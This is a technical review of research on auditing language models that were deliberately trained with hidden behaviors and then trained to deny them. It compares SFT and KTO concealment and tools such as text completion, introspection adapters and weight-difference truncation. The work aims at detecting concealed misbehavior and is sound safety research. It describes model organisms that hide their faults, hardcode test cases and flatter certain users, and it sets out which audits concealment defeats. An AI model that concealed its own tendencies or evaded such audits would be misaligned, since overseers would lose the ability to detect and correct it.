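White-box tools follow a similar but weaker pattern. On SDF models with SFT concealment, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the corresponding TD models, they did about as well as chat. The SDF average includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points below chat on those models, so the other four tools averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering with the confession-derived vector did best, each beating chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder added little on any group of models.

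Even on these favorable targets, white-box tools did worse than the scaffolded black-box ones. In the comments on the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, one reader saw this as bad for interpretability and among the worst outcomes they had expected, because white-box tools did no better even though the concealment training had targeted only black-box questioning. Another agreed but thought the result counted mainly against current white-box tools, since researchers have tried only a small part of what is possible. The second reading seems to fit the data better. Three of the five tools could only summarize the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, which is a narrow use of access to a model's internals.

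### Two behaviors that chat alone missed

One of the 14 models is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the user brings up specific legislation. On the SDF version with SFT concealment, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's report listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. This led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model's bias against regulating AI became clear. The agent did even better on this model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

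The sparse autoencoder is nearly useless on average but can make a large difference for a particular behavior. Skepticism about regulation, for example, has an obvious topic, and feature labels describe topics well.

Contextual optimism depends on who the user is, not on the topic, so an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic will see nothing unusual. The agent rarely found this behavior through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the SDF model and 14 of 16 on the TD model, both with SFT concealment. When made to write the user's messages, the target model wrote lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent then posed as staff of various AI companies and noticed that one company's researchers got much warmer answers.

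The success on the TD model is a little surprising, since TD didn't train it to write the user's side of a conversation. TD did train it to answer users from Anthropic, though, and apparently this was enough for it to produce such users itself. The case is also an exception to the general pattern, because the tool worked about equally well whichever way Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behavior in.

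### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran *static evaluations*, which test the tools without an agent, to separate the evidence a tool provides from the agent's use of it. They collected a fixed set of outputs from each tool. For text completion, these were 50 continuations of the word "Dear". In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the outputs in one prompt and guessed ten behaviors. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knew the true behavior, judged whether each output would point an auditor toward it. Some tools that provided good evidence in these evaluations still didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

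Part of the gap arises because the agent never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When given the unscaffolded tool, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the SDF behaviors that scaffolded text completion reliably reveals. It also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

Misleading output does more damage because it draws the agent away from what would have worked. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only agents almost never brought up. On SDF models with SFT concealment, Petri's summaries lowered the detection rate by five points. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults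 they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

An agent may also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this escalation, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

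*Natural language autoencoders*, a newer white-box tool, run into the same difficulty. Such an autoencoder consists of two language models trained together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to reconstruct the vector from the description. An independent test applied it to the Llama models of AuditBench, including those without concealment training, and used both static evaluations. For the model that plants loopholes in reward functions, the score was zero on the evaluation that required a guess and 0.34 on the one that looked for evidence of the known behavior. For skepticism about AI regulation and for contextual optimism, the scores were zero and 0.16 respectively on those two evaluations. The descriptions contained clues to these behaviors, but not enough to identify them from the descriptions alone. The test had only five runs per model and did not try the autoencoder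 as a tool for an agent.

The gap explains some of the low scores on SDF and TD models but not others. Unscaffolded text completion does poorly on SDF models because Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly uses it. The scaffolded version shows that the evidence is there, so a more capable agent might well find it without scaffolding. On TD models, an auxiliary model already invents varied inputs, yet the tool still adds little. A better agent may learn more from the same outputs, but the agent's neglect of the tool can't be the main reason for the low scores.

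### Why documents make a model easier to audit

The most direct explanation is that documents teach a model to make statements about itself, while transcripts teach it only the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any concealment training, models trained on documents (SDF) confessed on about 51% of held-out prompts and models trained on transcripts (TD) on about 9%. Every SDF model confessed frequently. Most TD models didn't confess reliably, although some did when prefilled. The transcripts didn't need to describe the behavior they taught, and Sheshadri and colleagues consider even the 9% a surprising case of introspection.

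This would explain why raw text completion does so well on SDF models. If the prompt opens like a news article or a research report, the model may continue with a finding from one of the fictional evaluations. Concealment training used conversations, so it may have left what the model writes in plain documents largely unchanged. If so, the tool recovers a description of an audit from the training documents. That is a legitimate way to find the behavior in these models, but it won't work on a model that was never trained on descriptions of its own faults.

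The same explanation could apply to the white-box tools, though nobody has tested this directly. The three fixed reports come from activations on generic investigation prompts. An SDF model has learned facts about PRISM-4, and a question about PRISM-4 may activate them even if the model then gives a bland answer. A TD model has learned how to respond in certain situations, so if the prompts don't create such a situation, the activations may contain little trace of the behavior.

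The amount of training data, rather than its format, might explain the difference. SDF models were trained on 40,000 documents about the behavior and TD models on 3,000 conversations that showed it, and AuditBench has no models that separate the two effects. But quantity alone doesn't explain the pattern across tools very well. If documents simply made every behavior more prominent, chat should have improved much more on SDF models than it did.

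TD models do contain some usable information about their behavior. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained several hundred models with known behaviors, then trained one LoRA adapter jointly across them so that each model, with the adapter attached, described its own behavior when asked. The paper tested the adapter on two of AuditBench's TD models, one with contextual optimism and one with hardcoded test cases. Neither model had ever disclosed its behavior under direct questioning or more adversarial attempts. Although the adapter had never been trained on those behaviors, the models described them correctly in 22% and 26% of responses with it attached.

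A very small adapter produces much of this effect. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 69% of a full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the model already contains the information and needs only a little training to report it. This is plausible, but their adapters have a high rate of false positives and often attribute behaviors from their own training set to models that don't have them.

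The investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. These comparisons use rates from before the KTO data was corrected. Scaffolded text completion has since reached 58.0%, so it is unclear whether the adapter is still ahead.

### Removing part of the fine-tuning

Other researchers have since tried new tools on the AuditBench models, and several of these tools depend even more on the training data than the original 13 configurations do. One of them, from the post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, tries to undo the concealment training while keeping the behavior. It requires the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. For each weight matrix, the auditor takes the difference $\Delta W$ between the two models and applies singular value decomposition, which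 writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$, with a strength $\sigma_i$. The auditor keeps only the strongest part, adds it to the original weights, and questions the resulting model.

This can only work if the first part carries most of the change. A common way to check is the stable rank,

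$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which equals 1 if there is a single part and grows as the others gain strength. With strengths of 10, 3 and 1, for example, it is 1.1. In an SDF model from the Qwen3-14B version of AuditBench, most of the matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The hypothesis behind the method is that the strongest part encodes the hidden behavior and the weaker ones encode the concealment. The post itself calls this speculative, since there is no strong theoretical reason for training to sort the two so neatly.

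Each truncated model answered 15 generic prompts that invited a confession, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. This found the behavior 85–98% of the time on SDF models but 18–38% of the time on TD models, which is no better than chat. For example, with the full adapter, the contextual optimism model's answers described only one fault, hedging too much. After truncation, its answers raised the possibility that it was too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

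One proposed reason for the difference is that truncation can at best restore the model as it was before concealment training, and TD models seldom confessed even then. The averages alone don't prove this, because if every TD model confessed 9% of the time, a set of 15 answers would have about a 76% chance of including at least one confession. The explanation works only if a few models account for most of the confessions, which fits the finding that most TD models didn't confess reliably. The other proposed reason is that the adapters of TD models have higher stable ranks, so their first parts may not separate the behavior from the concealment as well. Both reasons could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

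The high scores on SDF models should also be read with some caution. GPT-5 did the guessing here, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the audits in AuditBench, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 rather than the method. The method also benefits from each AuditBench model having exactly one hidden behavior. An open reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game has 52 habits. Keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three. With three parts, GPT-5 also began to suspect that reward models were involved.

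*Adversarial decoding* works on the model's outputs and leaves its weights alone. It compares the logits of the fine-tuned model with those of a reference model and amplifies the difference, so that tokens which fine-tuning made more likely come to the surface even if they were still too unlikely to appear in normal text. The interpretability company Goodfire had proposed a closely related method, for which Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* gives the formula

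$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\ell$ stands for a token's logit before or after the additional training and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Say the next word after "Europe should side with" is "Ukraine", with a logit of 3 both before and after training, while "Russia" has risen from 0 to 1. The model will usually continue with "Ukraine", and an auditor could read many answers without noticing anything. With $\alpha = 3$, the logit for "Russia" becomes 4 and overtakes it.

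*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding performs as well as truncation on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding has the practical advantage that an auditor who can see a model's logits but doesn't have the original model can use a reference with a safety prompt instead.

### Tools that do well on models trained on conversations

The advantage of SDF models is not a law of auditing. It disappears, for the most part, with a tool that builds on introspection adapters. Such an adapter needs hundreds of models with known behaviors as training examples, and if it sees the same ones too often, it memorizes them. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, create additional examples without training any more models. They average the weights of two fine-tuned models,

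$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\theta_j,$$

and have a language model combine the two descriptions into one. This relies on an earlier finding that models with the same starting point can usually be averaged, and that the average behaves like a mixture of the two. For AuditBench they used equal weights, which turned 520 models based on Qwen3-14B into more than 16,000 possible pairs.

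Without the averaged models, the adapter's performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 training steps, when it had been trained on each model about 18 times, but with them it kept improving. Boëlle and colleagues measured the share of 50 self-reports that named the right behavior, a stricter standard than one correct guess out of ten. WaXup raised this share by 5.1 points on TD models with SFT concealment and by 7.3 points on those with KTO. On SDF models, the gains were 3.7 points with SFT and 0.36 points with KTO.

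The relative improvements they report imply final levels of 23–24% for both groups of TD models and for the SDF models with SFT concealment, and below 10% for the SDF models with KTO. Which models are hard to audit depends on the tool, however. Boëlle and colleagues call the SDF models with KTO the hardest in AuditBench, but in the revised results for the investigator agent, the TD models with KTO are the hardest, and scaffolded text completion succeeds on more than 80% of runs with those SDF models.

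The adapter's training probably explains this. Most of its 520 example models learned their behaviors from responses that a language model wrote while following instructions to behave in a certain way. TD works in much the same way, but SDF doesn't. Boëlle and colleagues similarly suspect that the SDF models with KTO are too different from the examples for the adapter to transfer. Text completion favors SDF models instead, because it recreates the conditions of SDF. Each tool works best on models whose training resembles the data or format the tool relies on.

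Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, present another tool that works on TD models, without requiring the model to describe anything. They train the target a little further on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, but update only a small random fraction of the adapter's parameters. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behavior under this restriction, while an ordinary model should not. If they update too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and if they update all of them, both learn equally well.

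Kane and colleagues tried this on seven TD models with KTO concealment from the Qwen3-14B version of AuditBench, chosen because they clearly showed their behavior. The examples were related to the hidden behavior but didn't match it. For the model that is skeptical of AI regulation, for instance, the 200 examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment of frontier models. All seven models could be distinguished from plain Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter's parameters were updated. The auditor needs a rough idea of what to look for, so the method is better suited to checking a suspicion than to searching without one. Because it uses no investigator agent, its results can't be compared with AuditBench's detection rates.

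## Training a model to deny its hidden behavior

Kane and colleagues tried their method on TD models with KTO concealment, the group on which most of AuditBench's tools do worst. Concealment training has its own data and objective, and its effect varies from tool to tool about as much as the effect of choosing between documents and conversations.

### What the two kinds of concealment training optimize

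SFT and KTO concealment start from the same kind of data, which pairs questions about the hidden behavior with answers that don't reveal it. To create these pairs, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model interrogate a version of Claude that was playing PRISM-4 and try to make it admit the behavior. Whenever Claude admitted it, another model rewrote the reply to remove the admission and keep the rest.

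SFT trains the target model to predict the unrevealing answers, and its loss depends only on how probable those answers are. If two models each give a bland denial a 60% chance, they have the same loss, even if one gives the remaining 40% to small talk and the other gives it to a confession. SFT reduces confessions only because raising the denial's probability leaves less for all other answers.

KTO treats these two models differently, because it also uses the original confessions, labeled as bad. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired its formula. For a response $y$ to a question $x$, let

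$$r = \ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the model gave to the response before this stage of training and $p$ is the probability it gives now. Leaving out optional weights, KTO maximizes the average of

$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(r - z)) & \text{if the response is good}\\ \sigma(\beta(z - r)) & \text{if it is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The baseline $z$ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the benefit of further changes levels off.

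With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z = 0$, a confession that is as likely as before has a value of 0.5. If the model makes it 22,000 times less likely, $r$ is −10 and the value rises to 0.73, and making it even less likely would raise the value further. In an answer of 200 tokens, a 22,000-fold drop requires only about a 5% lower probability per token.

The two methods also differ in that KTO trains on many confessions, as answers to avoid, while SFT concealment trains on none. With KTO, even a TD model, whose transcripts never had to describe its behavior, is trained on first-person descriptions of it. In the Qwen3-14B version of AuditBench, the KTO concealment adapter also had more capacity, with a rank of 128 compared with 64 for SFT, according to Boëlle and colleagues. Differences between the two groups of models therefore can't all be attributed to the penalty on confessions.

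Both methods mix in 1,000 transcripts that show the behavior, so that the model doesn't lose it while learning to deny it. As a result, every SDF model in AuditBench has also had a small amount of TD. This training may strengthen the behavior as well as hide it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained their own models on four of the AuditBench behaviors. For some of these models, they ran SDF on the Llama model before its chat training and then transferred the result to the chat model. These models at first scored 32.1 points lower on expressing the behavior than ordinary SDF models did, but after KTO concealment the gap was only 2.1 points. Nutter and colleagues suggest that the replayed transcripts may have narrowed it.

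### Confession rates before and after

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% to about 2% in SDF models and from about 9% to about 1% in TD models. SFT reduced the rates less, and SDF models still confessed more often than TD models after SFT.

Models trained with SFT concealment also confess more readily under pressure than those trained with KTO. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, asked each of the 14 SDF models with SFT concealment 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other AI assistants. With the usual PRISM-4 system prompt, the models confessed in about 4% of their answers. The rate was 7% when the system prompt told them they had a secret goal and should be open about it, and 22% when it forbade them to deny having a goal. With that last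 prompt, the SDF models with KTO confessed in 0.3% of answers, or about eight out of 2,800.

KTO thus leaves SDF and TD models almost equally unwilling to confess, but the results for the individual tools show that the two groups still differ in how hard they are to audit. This suggests that auditors do not catch models mainly by getting them to confess.

### The error in the first KTO models

The rates of 2% and 1% come from models with a defect. While checking audit transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some target models finished their own reply and then wrote the user's next message. A classifier found these fabricated user turns in 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts, 2,235 of which came from KTO models. The cause was an error in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the good response, so the training rewarded the models for writing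 as the user.

The SDF model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on fabricated user turns most often, in 66.3% of its responses. After Sheshadri and colleagues retrained it on corrected data, the share fell to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Three of the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests. They still wandered off topic at times and made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4.

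The error seems to have affected some tools more than others. The best tool's detection rate was 53% before the correction, the figure Shenoy and colleagues cite, and 58.0% after it, when the best tool was scaffolded text completion. Only half of the 56 models had KTO concealment, so if nothing else changed, text completion must have gained about ten points or more on those models. The detection rate for chat alone fell by about a point and a half overall, which implies a fall of about three points on the KTO models. One possible reason is that a fabricated user turn had shown the agent the kind of user the model predicts, which is the same information that user persona sampling provides.

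It isn't always clear which release a later study used:

- Shenoy and colleagues published in April 2026 and compare their adapter with the uncorrected detection rates, so they almost certainly used the first release.
- Boëlle and colleagues used the Qwen3-14B models, and it is unclear whether those included corrected KTO versions.
- Nutter and colleagues trained their own models, so what matters is whether they reused the faulty data, which is also unclear.
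- Prasanna and colleagues published in October 2026 but cite AuditBench with its original list of authors.

One answer that Prasanna and colleagues reproduce suggests that the model came from the first release. A user asks a KTO model to edit a sentence about a restaurant. The model edits it, asks whether the user is writing a review, and adds "The flow is much clearer now!", which sounds like the user's reply. One example isn't conclusive, but this looks very much like the defect that Sheshadri and colleagues describe.

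### How KTO changes what the tools find

In the corrected results, an agent that can only chat does about equally well whichever way the model was trained to conceal its behavior. The averages that Sheshadri and colleagues report imply that chat alone identified the behavior in about 34% of runs on KTO models and 37% on SFT models. Other tools lose much more of their effectiveness. The average detection rate across tools is 22.2% on TD models with KTO, compared with 51.3% on SDF models with SFT. On the TD models with KTO, nine of the 12 additional tools do worse than chat alone, and none beats it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

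On SDF models, scaffolded text completion does almost as well with KTO (82.6%) as with SFT. The white-box tools average 6.7 points above chat on SDF models with SFT, but 3.5 points below chat on SDF models with KTO and 3.8 points below it on TD models with KTO.

Text completion leads chat by at most 2.1 points in the hardest group (TD with KTO). If difficulty had risen uniformly, every tool's log-odds of success would have fallen by the same amount, and the lead would be nearly 50 points. The average over tools falls by about 1.3 in log-odds from the easiest group (SDF with SFT) to the hardest. That drop would take text completion from 86.6% to 64% and chat from 40.2% to 15%.

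The results also don't fit well with the idea that some tools are more sensitive than others to a single underlying difficulty. Training on transcripts instead of documents lowers text completion's performance several times as much, in log-odds, as it lowers that of the white-box tools. If KTO raised the same difficulty further, it should again hurt text completion by far the most. On SDF models, however, text completion loses only 0.3 in log-odds, while the white-box tools lose their whole advantage over chat. This is weaker evidence than the near-disappearance of text completion's lead on TD models, because differences in one or two of the 14 behaviors could produce a change of that size in the white-box average.

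Text completion probably survives KTO on SDF models because KTO penalizes confessions only in the assistant's replies, not in plain documents.

The white-box tools' poor results may have a more mundane cause. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, all with SFT concealment. A noise threshold that suits SFT models might remove the useful part of a report on a KTO model. They also included those 12 models in the final results, so 12 of the 28 SFT models, but none of the 28 KTO models, were used both to tune the tools and to score them.

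KTO may also weaken the steering vector derived from confession-eliciting openings. Sheshadri and colleagues compute this vector separately for each model, and KTO trains the model not to confess after such openings, so in a KTO model the vector may have much less to do with the hidden behavior.

Nobody has yet retuned the tools on KTO models, so the 3.5-point shortfall has been shown only for these tools at these settings, and it could easily shrink or disappear with retuning. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the results on TD models with KTO as a whole, because the scaffolded black-box tools also lose their advantage there and have no comparable thresholds.

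### Do KTO models hide the behavior or no longer know about it?

Prasanna and colleagues consider two explanations for why KTO models confess so little. KTO may have made them more inclined to hide what they know about themselves, or it may have damaged their *introspective access*, meaning their awareness of the behavior. Better questioning by an auditor might overcome a tendency to hide, but it can't get a model to report a behavior it is unaware of.

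In their main experiment, Prasanna and colleagues used a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The teachers were AuditBench's SDF models, and the student was the original Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered ordinary requests, such as to edit a sentence or write a tweet, and the student learned to imitate the probabilities the teacher gave to each token. The researchers then asked the student about its hidden goal, hoping it would pick up the teacher's knowledge of the behavior faster than the teacher's habit of denying it.

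This worked well with SFT teachers. Under the system prompt that forbids denials, the teachers confessed in 22% of answers and the students in 65%. With KTO teachers, the confession rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%.

The students' rates are the highest of 35 checkpoints saved during training, which inflates them somewhat. Selecting the SFT teachers' rate the same way would raise it from 22% to about 26%, so the gain with those teachers is real. The gain also doesn't depend on the student seeing the behavior in the data. When Prasanna and colleagues removed every answer in which the behavior was visible, the students confessed about as often as before. The model that grows more cheerful over a conversation can't show its habit in single replies, yet its students described the habit in over 80% of their answers. This is an example of *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait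 from data that seems unrelated to it.

The 7% for students of KTO models is harder to interpret, because about half of it might have appeared without any hidden behavior to transfer. As a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on the answers of an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behavior. Under pressure to name a goal, this student made one up, often about keeping users engaged, and the judge sometimes accepted this as a confession. The rate was 16.5% for two of the behaviors and at most 1.5% for each of the other 12, an average of no more than 3.6%. Most of the rest of the 7% comes from a few behaviors, especially the wish for users to become emotionally attached, which reached 38%.

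These students therefore learned little about the behavior, but both explanations predict that. Prasanna and colleagues favor the explanation that the models lost introspective access, and their best evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. They gave each teacher a question and the beginning of a confession, then decoded the activation at the point where the model would have to name its goal. The descriptions mentioned the hidden behavior 32–41% of the time for SFT models, depending on the system prompt, and only 5–6% of the time for KTO models.

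This difference is large, but it may depend more on what the model is about to write than on what information it has retained about its behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues also used one of this test's openings, in which the model warns itself not to reveal its secret goal, to provoke confessions for the concealment data. KTO penalized naming the behavior after such an opening. If a model had learned to write something else there, its activations at that point would probably represent something else too, even if it could still describe the behavior in another context.

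Prasanna and colleagues also point out that the KTO models show their hidden behavior in reply to ordinary requests much more often than SFT models do, and sometimes incoherently. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers, for example, responded to a simple classification task by addressing "@AnthropicSafetyStaff" and praising their work on AI safety. A model that was carefully hiding something would probably not do this. But if these models came from the first release, the faulty data may partly explain their behavior.

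Their third piece of evidence is that activation oracles help the investigator agent much more on SFT models than on KTO models. The corrected results show a similar pattern for white-box tools in general. But Sheshadri and colleagues tuned those tools only on SFT models, so the pattern doesn't show that KTO models contain less information about their hidden behavior.

The experiment also provides some evidence that KTO models do hide the behavior. Several students confessed more often as training went on, then less often. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student first learns about the behavior and later learns to conceal it. Consistent with this, the decline largely disappeared when the teacher had never been trained to conceal. Confessions also rose and then fell among students of KTO models, which suggests that these students learned to conceal too. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge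 this but note that the students may instead have picked up their teachers' odd behavior or lack of awareness.

In one sense, KTO can't have erased what the models knew. Sheshadri and colleagues froze the adapter that contains the behavior, trained a second adapter to conceal it, and added the two. Whatever the first adapter stored is still part of the sum, and subtracting the second would bring back a model that confesses. KTO can only have stopped the combined model from using this knowledge, at least when it answers as the assistant.

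Results with other tools suggest that much of it remains usable. Text completion works on SDF models with KTO, so these models can still write about the behavior in plain text. Shenoy and colleagues report that 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their behavior correctly at least once with an introspection adapter attached. Even if all six failures were KTO models, the adapter would have worked on 22 of the 28 KTO models. But one correct description is weak evidence, because the adapter often invents behaviors and could name a common one, such as flattery, by luck. The KTO models were also probably the faulty ones.

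The open reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game is not part of AuditBench, so the faulty data does not affect it. It was trained to suppress disclosure with DPO, which, like KTO, trains a model away from answers labeled as worse. Without an introspection adapter, its answers to 100 questions disclosed two of its 52 habits. With the adapter, its answers disclosed 16, but they never mentioned trying to score well with reward models. Training against disclosure had evidently not removed the information about those habits from the model.

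The answer may also depend on how the behavior was trained into the model. In Boëlle and colleagues' experiments, KTO made correct self-reports much rarer than SFT did on SDF models, but not on TD models. Text completion showed the reverse pattern. On SDF models with KTO, an adapter trained in the usual way did barely better than no adapter. Neither tool by itself can show whether a model retains information about its behavior.

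The evidence favors an explanation between the two, at least for SDF models. The model still has the knowledge and can express it in a document, but has much less access to it when answering as the assistant. A fairer test would decode the activations of corrected KTO models while they continue a report about PRISM-4, without being asked to confess. If the decoded descriptions mentioned the behavior about as often as they do for SFT models, that would be strong evidence against a general loss of knowledge.

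The question also affects how well KTO models represent the models that auditors worry about most. Prasanna and colleagues argue that an AI system coherently pursuing a harmful goal would have to be aware of that goal to notice opportunities to act on it. If KTO models are hard to audit because they have lost awareness of their hidden behavior, that reason would not apply to such a system.

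## Comparing training methods when the behavior is equally strong

A behavior that appears more often is easier to find, however it was trained into the model. Suppose a model slants toward Russia in 5% of its conversations about foreign policy. An auditor who holds ten such conversations has a 40% chance of seeing the slant at least once. If the rate is 20%, the chance is 89%. White-box tools may also work better, because training that makes a behavior more frequent often changes the model's activations more.

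AuditBench's comparison of SDF and TD models doesn't control for the strength of the behavior. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers have to train the same behavior in several ways until it is equally strong, then compare the tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) did this for white-box tools on small models. It followed up an earlier finding about why such tools do so well on many model organisms.

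### A shift in activations on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning (fine-tuning on data about a single subject) can change how a model processes text on any subject. Minder and colleagues demonstrated this on 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

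The activation difference lens measures this shift on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the change in the middle-layer activation from before to after fine-tuning over the $N$ samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{before}}_{j,n}\right)$$

This average points toward the subject of the training data. That is surprising because the opening words of a random web page rarely have anything to do with cakes, so one would not expect a few new facts about baking to affect how the model processes them.

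One of two ways to read $\bar\delta_j$ is *Patchscope*. The auditor writes a prompt that repeats each word, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for what the inserted vector represents. For one model trained on false facts about cake, the top word was "Culinary". The average share of the top 20 tokens that were relevant to the training data ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the type of model organism and the base model.

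The auditor can also use the shift as a steering vector. When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model produced "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had learned. With these readings and five questions to the model and its predecessor, it got at least the general subject right for 91% of the model organisms. With the readings but no questions, it did so for 82%. An agent with 50 questions but no readings did so for only 39%.

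Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making words about cakes a little more likely everywhere, regardless of the text. They tested this by removing the shift while the model ran:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{after}}$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the direction of $\bar\delta_j$. The activation along that direction returns to its value before fine-tuning, and the other changes from fine-tuning at that layer stay in place. On the training documents, the loss rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect from overfitting. It rose slightly for the Gemma model, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced the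 activations along unrelated directions.

Broader training leaves a much weaker trace. Comparisons of three ordinary chat models with their raw predecessors showed no clear trace of chat training, and models adapted to biomedical, food or remote-sensing images had only faint traces. By contrast, the narrow subject that model organisms were trained on still stood out when they were compared with the raw models, even though that difference also included all of chat training. A tool that relies on such traces may therefore do well on model organisms and badly on tendencies that arise in ordinary training.

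If a uniform dataset causes the shift, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 samples of web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even one web sample for every ten documents weakened the shift considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5.

But the models also came to believe the false facts less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose shift disappeared fastest. The mixing experiment therefore can't fully separate a behavior that is harder to read from one that is just weaker. The harmful-advice models are better evidence that mixing has an effect of its own, because adding ordinary conversations weakened their shift but left them nearly as misaligned. The agent with the readings still did better on these models than the agent with 50 questions.

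### Three behaviors and seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues chose three harmless behaviors, each triggered by a particular subject. One model gives false advice about baking cakes, drawn from eight false facts. Another favors Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the third mentions submarines in conversations about the military.

Their most unusual training method is *integrated* training, which puts the behavior into the data that the developers used to turn the model into an assistant. This is possible with OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, because its developers published their entire training pipeline and data. The researchers took the model from just before the DPO stage, which trains on 378,301 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They changed or added fewer than 2.5% of the pairs and ran the stage again.

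They changed the data differently for each behavior. For Italian food, a language model rewrote the preferred responses in about 1.2% of the pairs to favor Italian dishes. For submarines, they took pairs on military subjects from other datasets, had a language model add submarines to the preferred response, and used the original version as the rejected one. For cakes, they generated new pairs in which the two responses differ only in one false fact.

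Integrated training is meant to approximate a case where the developers' own data happened to favor the behavior. The model learns about submarines alongside everything else in this stage, so making submarines more likely everywhere would raise its loss on almost all the data.

The other six methods are *post-hoc*, meaning they start from the finished assistant. They are DPO, TD and SDF, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The TD conversations consist of the prompts and preferred responses from the post-hoc DPO pairs, so the two methods train on the same examples of the behavior with different objectives.

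The SDF documents here are news articles, advertisements, résumés and similar texts that express the behavior indirectly, whereas AuditBench's documents describe researchers discovering it in the model. If AuditBench's SDF models are easy to audit because their training documents describe the model itself, there is no reason to expect the same advantage here. None of the models had concealment training either.

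Training each of three behaviors with seven methods on two base models (OLMo and Gemma 3 1B) gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat the OLMo submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

### Making the behaviors equally strong

To measure the expression rate, Szablewski and colleagues gave each model 435 prompts on the triggering subject, and a language model judged whether each response showed the behavior. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until each model came close to the integrated one. These are the rates for the main OLMo models:

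| Behavior | Ordinary model | Integrated training | Post-hoc training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
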